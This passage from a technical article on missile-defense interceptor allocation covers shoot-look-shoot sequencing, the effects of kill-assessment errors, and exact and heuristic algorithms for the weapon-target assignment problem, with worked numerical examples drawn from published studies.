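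The model assumes a single threat, independent shots, constant speeds, perfect kill assessment and a track that the ship never loses. It also fires each salvo as soon as it can, which is not always best. In the 96% case, a faster assessment slightly lowered the kill probability because the ship fired the second shot earlier, at a range where it was less likely to hit.

### How sensor range buys looks

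Detecting a threat earlier lengthens the window if the interceptor can reach far enough to use the extra time. One more 35-second cycle requires about 10 km more range against a cruise missile at 300 metres per second, and 84 km more against a ballistic missile at 2.4 km per second. Radar range is hard to extend because it grows with the fourth root of the product of power, antenna area and gain, so tripling that product adds only about 32% to the range.

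The Defense Science Board's *Science and Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility* (2011) argued for what it called shoot-assess-shoot. The Board, which advises the Pentagon, had to judge whether the United States should try to hit regional missiles soon after their engines burned out. It concluded that the important factor is the time between the first and last possible shots, which it called battlespace. An early shot has little value in itself, and a later last shot adds as much battlespace as an earlier first one.

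Its example was a raid of 30 missiles with p = 0.85. The Board calculated that salvos of three would give a 50% chance of no leaker and salvos of four a 90% chance, and that firing one interceptor first would save 56% and 64% of the interceptors, respectively. If the shots are independent, however, salvos of two and three are enough to reach those probabilities. The savings then fall to 42.5% and 57%, which is still large.

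The Board also mapped where in Europe a defense would have time to assess its first shot before firing again. It assumed an interceptor launch 100 seconds after the attacking missile's engine burned out and 20 seconds for kill assessment. With slower interceptors at all four sites, shoot-assess-shoot was possible only in small pockets. A faster interceptor at one land site extended it to nearly the whole region. Those maps assumed that the necessary tracking data would be available. With realistic radars, the same coverage required a second land site in Poland and a large radar in eastern Turkey, with every site sharing its data. When the analysts disconnected the sites, all of the shoot-assess-shoot coverage and most of the salvo coverage disappeared.

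A defense can also check whether one layer's interceptors have hit before firing the next layer's. The Board considered firing two regional interceptors at an intercontinental missile early in its flight and using the more expensive homeland interceptors only if both missed. Even if each regional interceptor had a 0.4 probability of destroying the missile and cost one-third as much as a homeland interceptor, this could roughly halve the cost of the interceptors fired. It would require a very fast regional interceptor and a reliable way to tell whether the first shots had hit.

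Waiting reduces the area a site can defend, because the second shot has less time to fly. Wilkening estimated that covering the continental United States would typically take four to nine sites with shoot-look-shoot, but could take only one with salvos. An attacker could aim every missile at the area defended by one site, so each site would need enough interceptors for the whole attack. In the earlier example of ten missiles at p = 0.8, salvos of three use 30 interceptors. Firing one interceptor, then two more if it misses, uses 14 on average, but four sites with 14 each would hold 56. Wilkening concluded that shoot-look-shoot was probably not worth its cost for a thin national defense.

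### When the assessment is wrong

Kill assessment can fail in two ways. Let e be the chance that the defense calls a surviving threat dead, and f the chance that it calls a dead threat alive. The first error lets a threat through and the second wastes interceptors. If the defense fires s interceptors, looks once, and fires r more at any threat it believes alive, then

leak = (1 − p)^s × [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)^r]

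average fired = s + r × [(1 − p)^s (1 − e) + (1 − (1 − p)^s) f].

For one-then-two at p = 0.7, setting e to 10% doubles the leak, from 2.7% to 5.4%. The average number of interceptors fired falls from 1.6 with perfect assessment to 1.54, because the crew does not fire again at survivors it believes dead. Setting f to 10% as well raises the average to 1.68. The table gives results for all four sequences with both errors at 10%, assuming that errors in successive looks are independent.

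| Sequence | Average number fired | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Three together | 3 | 2.7% |
| Two, then one | 2.17 | 3.3% |
| One, then two | 1.68 | 5.4% |
| One at a time | 1.44 | 6.0% |

The sequence that uses the fewest interceptors now leaks the most, because every look is another chance to give up on a live threat. Adding interceptors after the look helps little. With one shot first, the leak cannot fall below 3% (0.3 × 0.1), however large the second salvo. A larger first salvo helps more. Two-then-two leaks 1.6% and uses 2.34 interceptors on average, both lower than for a salvo of three.

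A crew that demands stronger evidence before calling a threat dead will overlook fewer survivors but fire at more dead threats. The Board advised accepting that trade. If the crew calls half of all dead threats alive but mistakes only 1% of survivors for dead, one-then-two firing lets 3.0% of threats through and uses an average of 2.29 interceptors per threat. Even an assessment that wastes shots on dead threats can therefore save interceptors if it rarely overlooks a survivor.

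The acceptable error rate, e, depends on the goal. For a 90% chance of stopping all 30 missiles in the Board's example, each missile can have at most a 0.35% chance of getting through. A single first shot at p = 0.85 misses 15% of the time, so e must be below 2.3%; otherwise, no second salvo can meet the goal. The Board likewise found that an error of a few percent made waiting not worthwhile, and said that nobody had yet demonstrated assessment that good.

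Atkinson and colleagues are less concerned about a ship's crew mistaking a surviving missile for a destroyed one. They consider this very unlikely, because the survivor would still be flying fast toward the ship. They worry mainly about wasting shots after jamming or decoys, whose effect is harder to see. But Wilkening points out that in ballistic-missile defense, an interceptor may cut a Scud's empty fuel tank in two and leave the warhead intact. The break-up then looks like a kill on radar, so an error rate measured at sea would be a poor guide for that setting.

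A report that may be wrong is still useful. After one shot at p = 0.7, with a 10% chance of each kind of reporting error, a threat reported alive has a 79% chance of being alive, and one reported dead has a 4.5% chance. Glazebrook and Washburn proved that firing each shot at the threat most likely to be alive maximizes the expected number killed, if the threats and interceptors are identical and the defense fires one at a time. This rule does not always give the best chance of killing every threat, which matters if a single leaker would be a disaster. For example, if the defense has two shots, and one threat is certainly alive and another very probably dead, following the rule may mean firing both shots at the first and giving up any chance of killing both.

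Waiting can also expose a fault that affects every shot. If the chance of such a fault is 5%, as in the earlier illustration, and p = 0.7 otherwise, the chance that the fault is present rises to 15% after one observed miss, 37% after two and 66% after three. After two misses in a row, a crew has good reason to check the track or switch to another type of interceptor before firing a third shot, which it cannot do if it has fired all three together.

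### Launching the second round before the first result

When a result would arrive slightly after the last useful launch time, the defense can launch a second round without it and redirect the interceptors in flight. Suppose the 70-second cycle consists of 50 seconds of flight, 15 of assessment and 5 of decision, and the last useful launch is at 60 seconds. The defense launches the second round then. At 70 seconds it knows which threats survived the first round and can steer the interceptors already in the air toward them.

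In *Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System*, Pryluk, Shima and Golan (2016) present an algorithm for shoot-shoot-look firing. It chooses where to place the second round of interceptors, updates their positions during the assessment, and then assigns them to attackers according to the expected miss distance of each interceptor-attacker pair. They found that the algorithm could raise the defended target's chance of survival, or provide a given level of protection with fewer interceptors.

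In the example of two missiles and four interceptors, unrestricted redirection would raise the chance of stopping both missiles from 83% to 91.6%, the same as shoot-look-shoot. That is an upper limit because an interceptor can turn only so far. Redirection would also mean launching all four interceptors, whereas shoot-look-shoot uses three on average. According to Templin, US Navy tactics did not include such overlapping salvos in 2021.

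### Choosing a sequence

To choose a sequence, a planner needs the number of launches that fit in the window, the error rate e, and the largest leak L the commander will accept for each threat. The product (1 − p)^s × e is the part of the leak that no later shot can remove, so it has to stay below L.

| Situation | Sequence to prefer |
|---|---|
| Less than one cycle between the first and last useful launch | One salvo |
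| The same, but with several threats and interceptors that can change target in flight | Shoot-shoot-look |
| Time for one look, (1 − p) × e well below L, and n < 2 + 1/(1 − p) | One interceptor, then the rest |
| Time for one look, but a low p or a larger e rules out a single first shot | Two or more interceptors, then at least as many again |
| Time for a look after every shot, and e close to zero | One interceptor at a time |
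| An e so high that the first salvo would have to be nearly as large as a full salvo | One salvo |
| Waiting would leave places the commander must protect outside the defended area | One salvo for those places, and a look where time allows |

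## Dividing interceptors among many incoming missiles

A doctrine of two shots per missile requires twice as many interceptors as there are missiles. When the defense has fewer, each interceptor fired at one missile is unavailable for the others, so someone has to decide which missiles take priority. This is the static weapon-target assignment problem, which Manne formulated in 1958 for a defense that fires all its interceptors in one salvo.

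### The static problem

Suppose n threats arrive and the defense has m types of interceptor. In Kline's notation, the problem is to

minimize Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij)

subject to Σ_j x_ij ≤ w_i for every type i, where each x_ij is a whole number, zero or more.

- V_j is the value of threat j, meaning the damage it will do if it gets through.
- p_ij is the chance that one interceptor of type i destroys threat j.
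- x_ij is the number of interceptors of type i to fire at threat j. These are the numbers the defense chooses.
- w_i is the stock of type i.
- Σ_j adds over the threats, and Π_i multiplies over the types.

The product is the chance that threat j survives every shot at it. This is the salvo formula, extended to allow different interceptor types in the same salvo. Multiplying by V_j gives the expected damage from that threat, and the sum is the expected damage from the whole raid. Without the stock limits, the defense could treat each threat separately.

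Two interceptors of the same model in different launchers count as different types if only one of them can reach a certain threat, because p is zero for the other. In *A Suite of Weapon Assignment Algorithms for a SDI Mid-Course Battle Manager*, Metler, Preston and Hofmann (1990) described software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense programme of the 1980s. They also let p depend on the time of firing, and expected many of its values to be zero.

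### Sharing out identical interceptors

Suppose a defender has four identical interceptors and faces three threats worth 10, 6 and 3, with an illustrative kill probability p of 0.7 per shot against each threat. The marginal return of a shot is how much it reduces expected damage. For the k-th shot at a threat of value V, that is V × p × (1 − p)^(k−1).

| Threat | First shot | Second shot | Third shot |
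|---|---|---|---|
| A, worth 10 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| B, worth 6 | 4.2 | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| C, worth 3 | 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The marginal-return rule gives each interceptor in turn to the threat where it does most good. The first goes to A (7.0) and the next to B (4.2). The last two go to A again and to C, which tie at 2.1. The result is two shots at A, one at B and one at C, with an expected loss of

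10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3 = 3.6.

A fixed rule of two shots per threat, starting with the most valuable, assigns two interceptors to A, two to B and none to C. The expected loss is then 0.9 + 0.54 + 3 = 4.44, and C is certain to get through. The second shot at B reduces the expected loss by 1.26, but firing that interceptor at C would have reduced it by 2.1.

With six interceptors, both rules lose 1.71, so a crew that always trains with full launchers could use the fixed rule for years without noticing anything wrong.

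For identical interceptors, no assignment beats the marginal-return rule. Any way of firing four interceptors removes damage equal to the sum of four numbers from the table, so it cannot remove more than the sum of the four largest. Because the numbers in each row fall from left to right, the four largest never include a second shot without the first, so the rule can always choose them. DenBroeder, Ellison and Emerling published a proof in 1959. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, extended it to any problem in which each threat's returns never rise from one shot to the next. The kill probability may differ from threat to threat, but the interceptors must be interchangeable.

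If p is the same for all threats, a second shot at one threat is better than a first shot at another when the first threat's value times (1 − p) exceeds the other's value. The first threat must therefore be worth more than 2 times as much as the other at p = 0.5, 3.3 times as much at p = 0.7, and 10 times as much at p = 0.9. When interceptors are less reliable, there is more reason to concentrate them on the most valuable threats and not fire at the least valuable.

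When all threats have the same value, the rule spreads the shots evenly. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that even spreading minimizes the expected number of leakers for identical interceptors and identical threats in a single salvo. The core of the proof is an exchange. If one threat has at least two more shots than another, moving one interceptor across always lowers the expected number of leakers. Hong also covers raids with fewer interceptors than threats, where the best plan is to fire one interceptor at each of as many threats as possible. Optimality follows from the 1959 result too, since equal values are a special case of it, so the comparison with random assignment is more informative:

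| Raid | Leakers, even spreading | Leakers, random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 threats, 21 interceptors, p = 0.8 | 0.37 | 1.74 |
| 20 threats, 18 interceptors, p = 0.9 | 3.8 | 8.7 |

When launchers choose their targets without communicating, the result is close to random assignment. In the smaller raid, coordination stops almost four-fifths of the missiles that would otherwise get through, without using any extra interceptors.

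### Where the marginal-return rule fails

Suppose two threats, A and B, have equal value and the defense has two different interceptors. Interceptor 1 has a p of 0.9 against A and 0.8 against B. Interceptor 2 has a p of 0.8 against A and 0.1 against B.

The highest return is 0.9, so the rule assigns interceptor 1 to A. Interceptor 2 would then add only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 at A but 0.1 at B, so it goes to B. On average, 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 threats survive. The opposite pairing, with interceptor 1 at B and interceptor 2 at A, leaves 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The first assignment was the mistake, because it gained 0.1 at A but used up the only interceptor effective against B.

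The proof fails because the returns from successive shots at a threat are no longer fixed. The value of the next shot at B depends on which interceptors remain after earlier choices.

Launchers with different reach can cause the same failure even if every interceptor is the same model. Suppose the northern launcher can reach threats A and B, the southern one can reach only A, and each has one interceptor with p = 0.7. A is worth 10 and B is worth 9. A first shot at A from either launcher reduces the expected loss by 7, so the rule does not determine which one should fire it. If the northern launcher fires at A, the southern one can only fire at A again, and the expected loss is 0.9 + 9 = 9.9. If the southern launcher fires at A and the northern one fires at B, the expected loss is 3 + 2.7 = 5.7.

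### Stopping missiles or saving places

Minimizing the value of surviving threats makes sense when each leaker adds its own damage. But if a single leaker can destroy the place it hits, a second one there makes little difference. Hosein and Athans therefore also considered the value of the places that survive:

maximize Σ_k W_k × Π_(j in G_k) (1 − π_j S_j).

W_k is the value of place k, and G_k is the set of threats aimed at it. S_j is the chance that threat j survives all shots at it, the same product as before. π_j is the chance that threat j destroys the place if it gets through.

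The two goals can require opposite plans. Suppose three missiles are heading for each of two equally valuable air bases, any missile that gets through destroys the base it hits, and the defense has six interceptors, each with p = 0.7.

| Assignment | Average leakers | Average bases saved |
|---|---|---|
| One shot at every missile | 1.8 | 2 × 0.7³ = 0.69 |
| Two shots at each missile heading for one base, none at the rest | 3.27 | 0.91³ = 0.75 |

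The plan that lets more missiles through saves more bases. Hosein and Athans call this plan a preferential defense, and the one that only reduces the number of incoming missiles a subtractive defense. An attacker who aims several missiles at each target is in effect trying to make a subtractive defense useless.

Assigning interceptors one at a time by marginal return cannot produce the preferential plan, even when the interceptors are identical. The first interceptor fired in defense of a base adds no benefit, because the other two missiles still get through. Metler and colleagues likewise noted that there was no benefit in shooting at one missile of such a group while ignoring another.

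Hosein and Athans avoided this problem by comparing blocks of shots. In the air-base example, three interceptors save a base 34% of the time, or 0.114 bases per interceptor. Six save it 75% of the time (0.126 per interceptor) and nine save it 92% of the time (0.102), so blocks of six save the most bases per interceptor. They proved that if p and π are the same for every missile heading for a place, the best plan assigns those missiles numbers of shots that differ by at most one. Their method can fall short of the best plan only because of the one place where the interceptors run out partway through a block.

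Their earlier conference paper has a larger case, with ten equally valuable places, ten missiles heading for each, 200 interceptors, p = 0.7 and π = 0.8. The method defends six places with three shots per missile and a seventh with two, and it leaves the other three undefended. This saves 5.30 places on average, and no plan could average more than 5.36. Firing two shots at every missile would save about 4.7. If the places are towns, the choice of formula determines whether the software may leave three of them undefended.

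A preferential defense depends on knowing where each missile will land. Hosein and Athans say that a subtractive defense is the best available without that information. Metler and colleagues would also use the simpler formula when each place faces at most one missile, or when each leaker does so little damage that the damages can be added together. In either case the two goals coincide, and V_j is the value of the place multiplied by the damage one leaker would do.

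Metler and colleagues also multiplied V_j by the chance that the object is a real warhead and by the chance that an interceptor already in flight will fail to destroy it. Suppose an object is heading for a place worth 10, has a 50% chance of being a warhead, and already has one interceptor on its way with a 70% chance of destroying it. Its remaining value is 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

### Who supplies the values

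The software calculates V_j from the predicted impact point and the type of missile, but it can't determine what a place is worth. In the Strategic Defense Initiative software, each place had a value "assigned by the defense". American commanders today approve a ranked list of critical assets, which gives only their order. The formula depends on the ratios between values, so doubling every value changes nothing, but changing the ratios can change the allocation even when the order stays the same. In the three-threat example, values of 10, 6 and 3 give two, one and one shots, while values of 10, 6 and 1 give two, two and none, because C's first shot now returns only 0.7. Whoever converts the ranking into numbers is therefore deciding, perhaps without realising it, whether the defense will engage the third threat.

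A commander may also want guarantees that a sum of expected losses cannot provide. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, adds a ceiling on the chance that any particular threat gets through:

Π_i (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij) ≤ ε_j.

If the threat worth 3 must have no more than a 10% chance of getting through, it needs two shots. That leaves one shot for each of the others and raises the expected loss from 3.6 to 5.07. Applying the 10% limit to all three threats requires six interceptors. With only four, no assignment meets the limit, so the software needs a rule for what to do in that case.

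Norkin also considers maximizing the chance of stopping every threat, in which case the values don't affect the calculation. Firing two shots at one threat and one at each of the others stops all three 45% of the time, whichever threat gets the second shot. The fixed rule of two per threat can't stop all three because it uses all four shots on two threats.

### What NP-completeness means for a real raid

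In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that weapon-target assignment with different types of interceptor is NP-complete. The result concerns the yes-or-no question of whether any assignment keeps the expected loss below a given figure. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, since it only requires calculating the expected loss, but finding one that stays below the figure may take far longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose answers are quick to check. A fast method for solving every case of one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them, where "fast" means that the time grows only as some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

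Hosein and Athans took the result to mean that finding the best assignment essentially requires trying them all. With 20 different interceptors and 20 threats, there are 20^20 possible assignments, or about 10^26, and a computer checking a billion per second would take about three billion years to try them all.

But the proof concerns the worst cases, and a method that is slow on those may be fast on most others. Ahuja and colleagues (2007) reported in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* that earlier exact methods could not solve even problems with 20 weapons and 20 targets. Within a few seconds, their own methods found the best assignment for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly the best for up to 200 of each. These methods exploit the structure of the problem instead of trying every assignment.

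An NP-complete problem can still have good approximate answers. Nithyanand, Toohill and Johnson (2014), in *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation*, showed that, for a fixed number of targets, a polynomial-time method can get as close to the best answer as the user likes, though the time grows steeply as targets are added. They also pointed out that Lloyd and Witsenhausen had proved only weak NP-completeness. Whether the problem is strongly NP-complete was still unknown in 2014. The hard cases may therefore require numbers with far more digits than anyone has for a kill probability.

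The difficulty also depends on the mix of interceptors. If they are interchangeable and the goal is to minimize the value of surviving threats, the marginal-return rule finds the best answer almost immediately for a raid of any size. Hosein and Athans wrote in 1990 that nobody had yet proved whether the problem was NP-complete or easy when the interceptors were interchangeable but the goal was to save the places under attack.

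For a mixed stock of interceptors, the result means that a supplier who promises the exact best assignment in a fixed time for any raid is almost certainly wrong. A reviewer should ask how large the test raids were and how far the assignments fell short of the best possible. A shortfall of 1% hardly matters if the kill probability could be either 0.5 or 0.8.

### When results arrive between rounds

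The dynamic version of the problem combines assignment with shoot-look-shoot. Hosein and Athans (1989), in *The dynamic weapon-target assignment problem*, set it out for two rounds and the goal of saving places:

maximize over x(1) the average of J(n(2), M − m₁).

Here x(1) is the first-round assignment, m₁ is the number of interceptors it uses, and M is the total stock. The list n(2) gives the number of surviving missiles heading for each place when round two begins. It is random because it depends on which shots hit. J is the most value the defense can expect to save with one final salvo, so each possible outcome of round one leads to its own static problem.

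One of their cases can be worked through by hand. Two missiles are heading for each of two bases of equal value, and any missile that gets through destroys its base. The defense has eight interceptors, each with a kill probability of p = 0.8. Firing two at each missile in a single salvo saves 2 × 0.96² = 1.84 bases on average. If the defense can fire in two rounds, the best plan is to fire one interceptor at each missile in the first round and keep four for the second.

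| Missiles surviving round one | Chance | Bases saved on average after round two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 2 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 1.998 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.28 |

The weighted average is 1.98, so the expected loss falls from 0.16 bases to 0.02. The number of bases saved rises and falls several times as m₁ increases, so a planner has to check every value of m₁.

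In larger cases, seeing the results also changes which places the defense tries to save. Each of the following cases has ten equally valuable places, with ten missiles heading for each place.

| Interceptors and p | Single salvo | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 200, p = 0.6 | Defends 5 places, saves 3.9 | Fires one shot at every missile first, saves at least 7.1 |
| 100, p = 0.8 | Defends 5 places, saves 3.3 | Fires one shot at each missile heading for 7 places first, saves at least 6.3 |

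A defense limited to one salvo has to abandon half the places at the start. With a second salvo, it can try to protect most or all of them and decide which to give up after seeing where the first shots missed. With 200 interceptors, a single salvo at p = 0.8 would save 6.6 places, fewer than the defense would save at p = 0.6 if it could see the results of one salvo before firing another.

If the kill probability p differs between rounds, the defense should fire more interceptors in the round with the higher p. Hosein and Athans tested 200 interceptors with p = 0.5 in round one and 0.7 in round two. Their method allocated 90 to round one and saved at least 6.9 places. With the probabilities reversed, it allocated 120 to round one and saved at least 7.7. A higher p helps more in round one because fewer missiles survive to round two.

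All these gains assume perfect kill assessment and enough time for the second round. The problem also requires much more computation than the static one, and Hosein and Athans solved it only approximately, for places whose attackers all had the same p.

### When the values or kill probabilities are wrong

Small errors in the values often leave the assignment unchanged. In the three-threat example, C can be worth anything from 1.8 to 6 and the best plan is still two shots at A and one each at B and C, apart from ties. Larger errors can change the assignment and raise the expected loss. If the software swaps the impact points of A and C, it fires one shot at the threat worth 10 and two at the threat worth 3, and the expected loss rises from 3.6 to 5.07.

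Wrongly assigning a missile a value of zero is far worse. If the software wrongly concludes that A will land in an empty field, it fires two shots each at B and C, and the expected loss is 10.81. Iron Dome crews can ignore rockets predicted to land in empty fields, so the system depends on reliable impact predictions.

An error in p can badly mislead a commander about the expected loss while hardly affecting the quality of the assignment. Suppose the true p in the same example is 0.3, not 0.7. The best plan would be three shots at A, one at B and none at C, with an expected loss of 10.6. The plan made for 0.7 has an expected loss of 11.2, which is only about 5% more than the best plan's but far above the 3.6 the commander was expecting.

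When the goal is to save places, the plan itself is much more sensitive. The table gives the average number of places saved in a single salvo, again for ten places and 200 interceptors, assuming that any missile that gets through destroys its target.

| Plan | True p = 0.6 | True p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two shots at every missile (best if p = 0.8) | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Four shots at each missile heading for five places (best if p = 0.6) | 3.9 | 4.9 |
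| Three shots at each missile heading for six places, two for a seventh | 3.3 | 6.2 |

A planner who assumes p is 0.8 when it is really 0.6 saves fewer than half as many places as the best plan would. A planner who makes the opposite mistake saves about a quarter fewer than possible. If both values are equally likely, the third plan saves the most places on average (4.7, against 4.2 and 4.4 for the other two), although it is not the best for either value. Software would choose this plan if given the midpoint, 0.7, as its single value for p, but not if given 0.6 or 0.8.

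Hosein and Athans found the same sensitivity when they varied p between 0.5 and 0.9. Changing π, the chance that a leaker destroys its target, affected the number of places saved but not the best plan. But a small change in the size of the raid could change the plan. With two interceptors per missile and p = 0.8, the best plan defended all ten places against 12 missiles each but only seven against 13 each, even though the stock of interceptors had grown in proportion. A radar that miscounts by one missile per place could make the software abandon three places it should have defended.

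Chen and colleagues recommend spreading shots evenly when the defense can fire in rounds but does not know which threats are harder to hit. This method requires no estimate of p. They proved that if the number of shots per round grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, even spreading takes at most a fixed number of extra rounds, on average, to clear the raid. Even spreading performs worst when the goal is to destroy every threat by a deadline, as it is for a ship or base that a single leaker could destroy.

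## Computing the assignment in the time available

Twenty distinct interceptors and twenty threats allow about 10^26 assignments, far too many to check, and even much smaller raids take too long. In *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Kline (2017) timed an exhaustive search. Five interceptors against five threats took 0.6 seconds, and ten against five took 38 minutes.

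The software must produce a good assignment by a fixed time and revise it as tracks change. The 600 km missile from the first section travels 2.4 km each second the software computes. The earlier shoot-look-shoot example showed that one extra second in the firing cycle can mean one fewer launch. Kline's later dissertation defines a method as "real-time" if it finishes within the missile's flight from launch to impact. That definition allows too much time, because the interceptor also needs time to fly.

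A practical program therefore keeps a valid assignment ready and improves it until the deadline. When a track changes, the program resumes from its current assignment.

A small case from the last section shows how the methods differ. Threats A and B are worth 1 each. Interceptor 1 has a kill probability of 0.9 against A and 0.8 against B, and interceptor 2 has 0.8 against A and 0.1 against B. The marginal-return rule sends interceptor 1 to A and interceptor 2 to B, for an expected loss of 1.0. Swapping the two interceptors reduces the expected loss to 0.4.

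### Exact search

An exact method must prove that no assignment beats the one it returns. It can do this without trying them all if it can calculate a lower bound, a figure below which the expected loss cannot fall for a whole group of assignments. The standard procedure, branch and bound, has four steps:

1. Find any valid assignment and record its expected loss.
2. Split the possibilities into groups, for example by whether interceptor 1 fires at A.
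3. Calculate a lower bound for each group, and discard the group if the bound is no better than the best assignment found so far.
4. Split the remaining groups again, and stop when none is left.

One way to get a lower bound on the expected loss is to allow fractions of an interceptor. In the earlier example, with four identical interceptors, p = 0.7 and threats worth 10, 6 and 3, the best plan has an expected loss of 3.6. With fractions allowed, the best plan leaves the same expected damage at each threat, (10 × 6 × 3 × 0.3⁴)^(1/3) = 1.13, or 3.40 in total. If the third threat gets no shot, the bound rises to 3 + 2 × (10 × 6 × 0.3⁴)^(1/2) = 4.39. This is more than 3.6, so the search can discard every assignment that leaves the third threat without a shot.

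Kline's 2017 program used bounds of this kind. It solved ten interceptors against five threats in 32 seconds on average and ten against ten in about eight minutes. For larger cases, Kline stopped the search after 1,000 groups. With twenty interceptors against twenty threats, that took 85 minutes and guaranteed only that the answer was within about 5% of the best. With ten against twenty, the guarantee was only within 31%, because the bound allows interceptors to be split into fractions that cover all twenty threats.

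Ahuja and colleagues, in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, had earlier obtained bounds from a network-flow problem, which computers solve quickly. The network gives each threat a slot for its first shot, another for its second, and so on. The return is exact for the first slot, but for later slots the method assumes that the earlier shots were the least effective available. This overstates the return and so gives a lower bound on the loss. In the two-interceptor case, the best flow puts interceptor 1 in B's first slot and interceptor 2 in A's. The loss from this assignment equals the bound of 0.4, so the assignment is optimal and the search can stop.

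Kline questioned part of the evidence for the exact results in this 2007 paper, which reported gaps of zero for some of its largest cases even though its branch-and-bound search had not finished on them. He suspected that the authors had assumed at most one shot per threat whenever threats outnumber interceptors. That assumption can exclude the best assignment. With threats worth 100, 25 and 25 and two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.6, firing both at the first threat gives an expected loss of 66, while firing one at the first and one at another gives 75. Kline's explanation is a conjecture, and he had asked the authors for clarification.

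Kline later ran the problem in BARON, a commercial optimization program, after rewriting the formula with logarithms and tightening the limits on its variables. BARON took an average of 0.5 seconds for 20 interceptors against 20 threats, 36 seconds for 40 against 40, and almost nine minutes for 80 against 80. It could not solve 80 interceptors against 40 threats in half an hour.

Grouping identical interceptors makes the problem much smaller. Norkin solved one case with 14 threats and 65 interceptors in 0.185 seconds on a laptop. The interceptors came in only three types, so the program chose 42 whole numbers instead of 910 yes-or-no values. The method uses straight lines to approximate the curve that relates shots to survival. Lines that touch the curve from below give a lower bound on the loss, and lines that join points on it give an upper bound. With the spacing Norkin used, the error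 in any threat's chance of survival is at most about 0.08, and more lines reduce it.

Norkin also cites a recent paper by Bertsimas and Paskov, *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-and-Cut* (2025). In methods of this type, the basic choice is a whole set of interceptors for one threat. The program can calculate the expected loss for each set exactly, so the awkward product in the formula disappears. But twenty interceptors form about a million possible sets for each threat, so the program begins with a few and adds others as it needs them:

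1. Choose the best combination of the sets listed so far, allowing fractions.
2. Derive a price for each interceptor from that solution, reflecting how much the defense would lose without it.
3. For each threat, look for an unlisted set that lowers the expected loss by more than its interceptors cost, and add it.
4. When no such set exists, add constraints ("cuts") that exclude fractional solutions, and branch if fractions remain.

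The prices also give an easily checked lower bound on the total loss. In the two-interceptor case, suppose interceptor 1 has a price of 0.7 and interceptor 2 a price of 0.6. The smallest possible sum of loss and interceptor prices is 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B. Subtracting the total price of the interceptors gives 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.3 = 0.4, so no assignment can have a total loss below 0.4.

Bertsimas and Paskov's title does not define "large-scale" or "seconds". For a missile-defense program, the important figures would be the longest solution time in the tests and the optimality gap remaining at the deadline.

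### Fast rules and ways to improve them

A construction heuristic builds one assignment step by step and does not try to prove that it is the best. Kline adapted a rule for a quiz that ends at the first wrong answer, in which the player should take questions in descending order of value × p/(1 − p). His program gives each pair of interceptor and threat the score

V_j × p_ij / (1 − p_ij),

makes the assignment with the highest score, multiplies that threat's value by 1 − p_ij, and repeats until it has used every interceptor. In the two-interceptor case it sends interceptor 1 to A, with a score of 9. Interceptor 2 then scores 0.4 against A and 0.11 against B, so it goes to A as well. The expected loss is 1.02, slightly worse than under the marginal-return rule.

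Kline's dissertation adds a repair step. The program forbids one of the highest-rated assignments, runs the quiz rule again, and keeps the new result if it is better. It does this for several assignments in turn, and a slower version also forbids them in pairs. The program finds the best answer, 0.4, as soon as it forbids interceptor 1 from firing at A.

Kline tested these methods on 20 random cases of each size, with threat values between 25 and 100 and kill probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. He also programmed Ahuja and colleagues' construction heuristic, which solves the network-flow problem, fixes the first-slot assignments, updates the threat values and repeats. The table gives each method's average time and average gap from the best answer that any of his methods found. The times for the method that forbids assignments come from a version that ranked them slightly differently.

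| Interceptors and threats | Quiz rule | Forbidding one | Forbidding one or two | Network flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 0.001 s, 14.8% | 0.01 s, 10.2% | 0.3–0.8 s, 1.7% | 1.6 s, 2.1% |
| 20 and 20 | 0.001 s, 8.9% | 0.01 s, 6.3% | 0.5–0.9 s, 1.7% | 2.2 s, 3.0% |
| 80 and 80 | 0.01 s, 4.3% | 0.08 s, 3.4% | 200–230 s, 1.4% | 177 s, 1.6% |
| 80 and 160 | 0.01 s, 1.1% | 0.2 s, 0.7% | 280–360 s, 0.02% | 22 minutes, 4.7% |

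A program could return the quiz rule's answer immediately and spend the remaining time improving it. For 20 against 20, less than a second of further computation cuts the average gap from 8.9% to 1.7%. For the largest raids, the slower version can't finish in time, but it can still return the best assignment it has found so far.

The small percentages in the last row make the results look better than they are. When 80 interceptors face 160 threats, at least 80 threats get no shot. If the values are spread evenly from 25 to 100, those 80 account for roughly 85% of the expected loss under any good plan. A gap of 1.1% in the total is then about 7% of the loss from the threats the defense engages. Some cases are also much worse than the average. At five against five, the quiz rule's average gap was 7.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points.

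Run time depends heavily on how the algorithm is programmed. Ahuja and colleagues reported run times of seconds even for 200 weapons against 200 targets, whereas Kline's version of their construction heuristic took 22 minutes for 80 against 160. A supplier that cites a published algorithm still has to show how fast its own code runs.

Neighborhood search starts from a complete assignment and looks for small changes that improve it. Moving one interceptor at a time cannot improve the bad pairing in the two-interceptor case. If interceptor 1 moves from A to B, the loss rises from 1.0 to 1.18, and if interceptor 2 moves from B to A, it rises to 1.02. Exchanging their targets lowers it to 0.4. Ahuja and colleagues used very large-scale neighborhood search, which covers chains of exchanges among many threats at once and finds promising ones without listing every chain.

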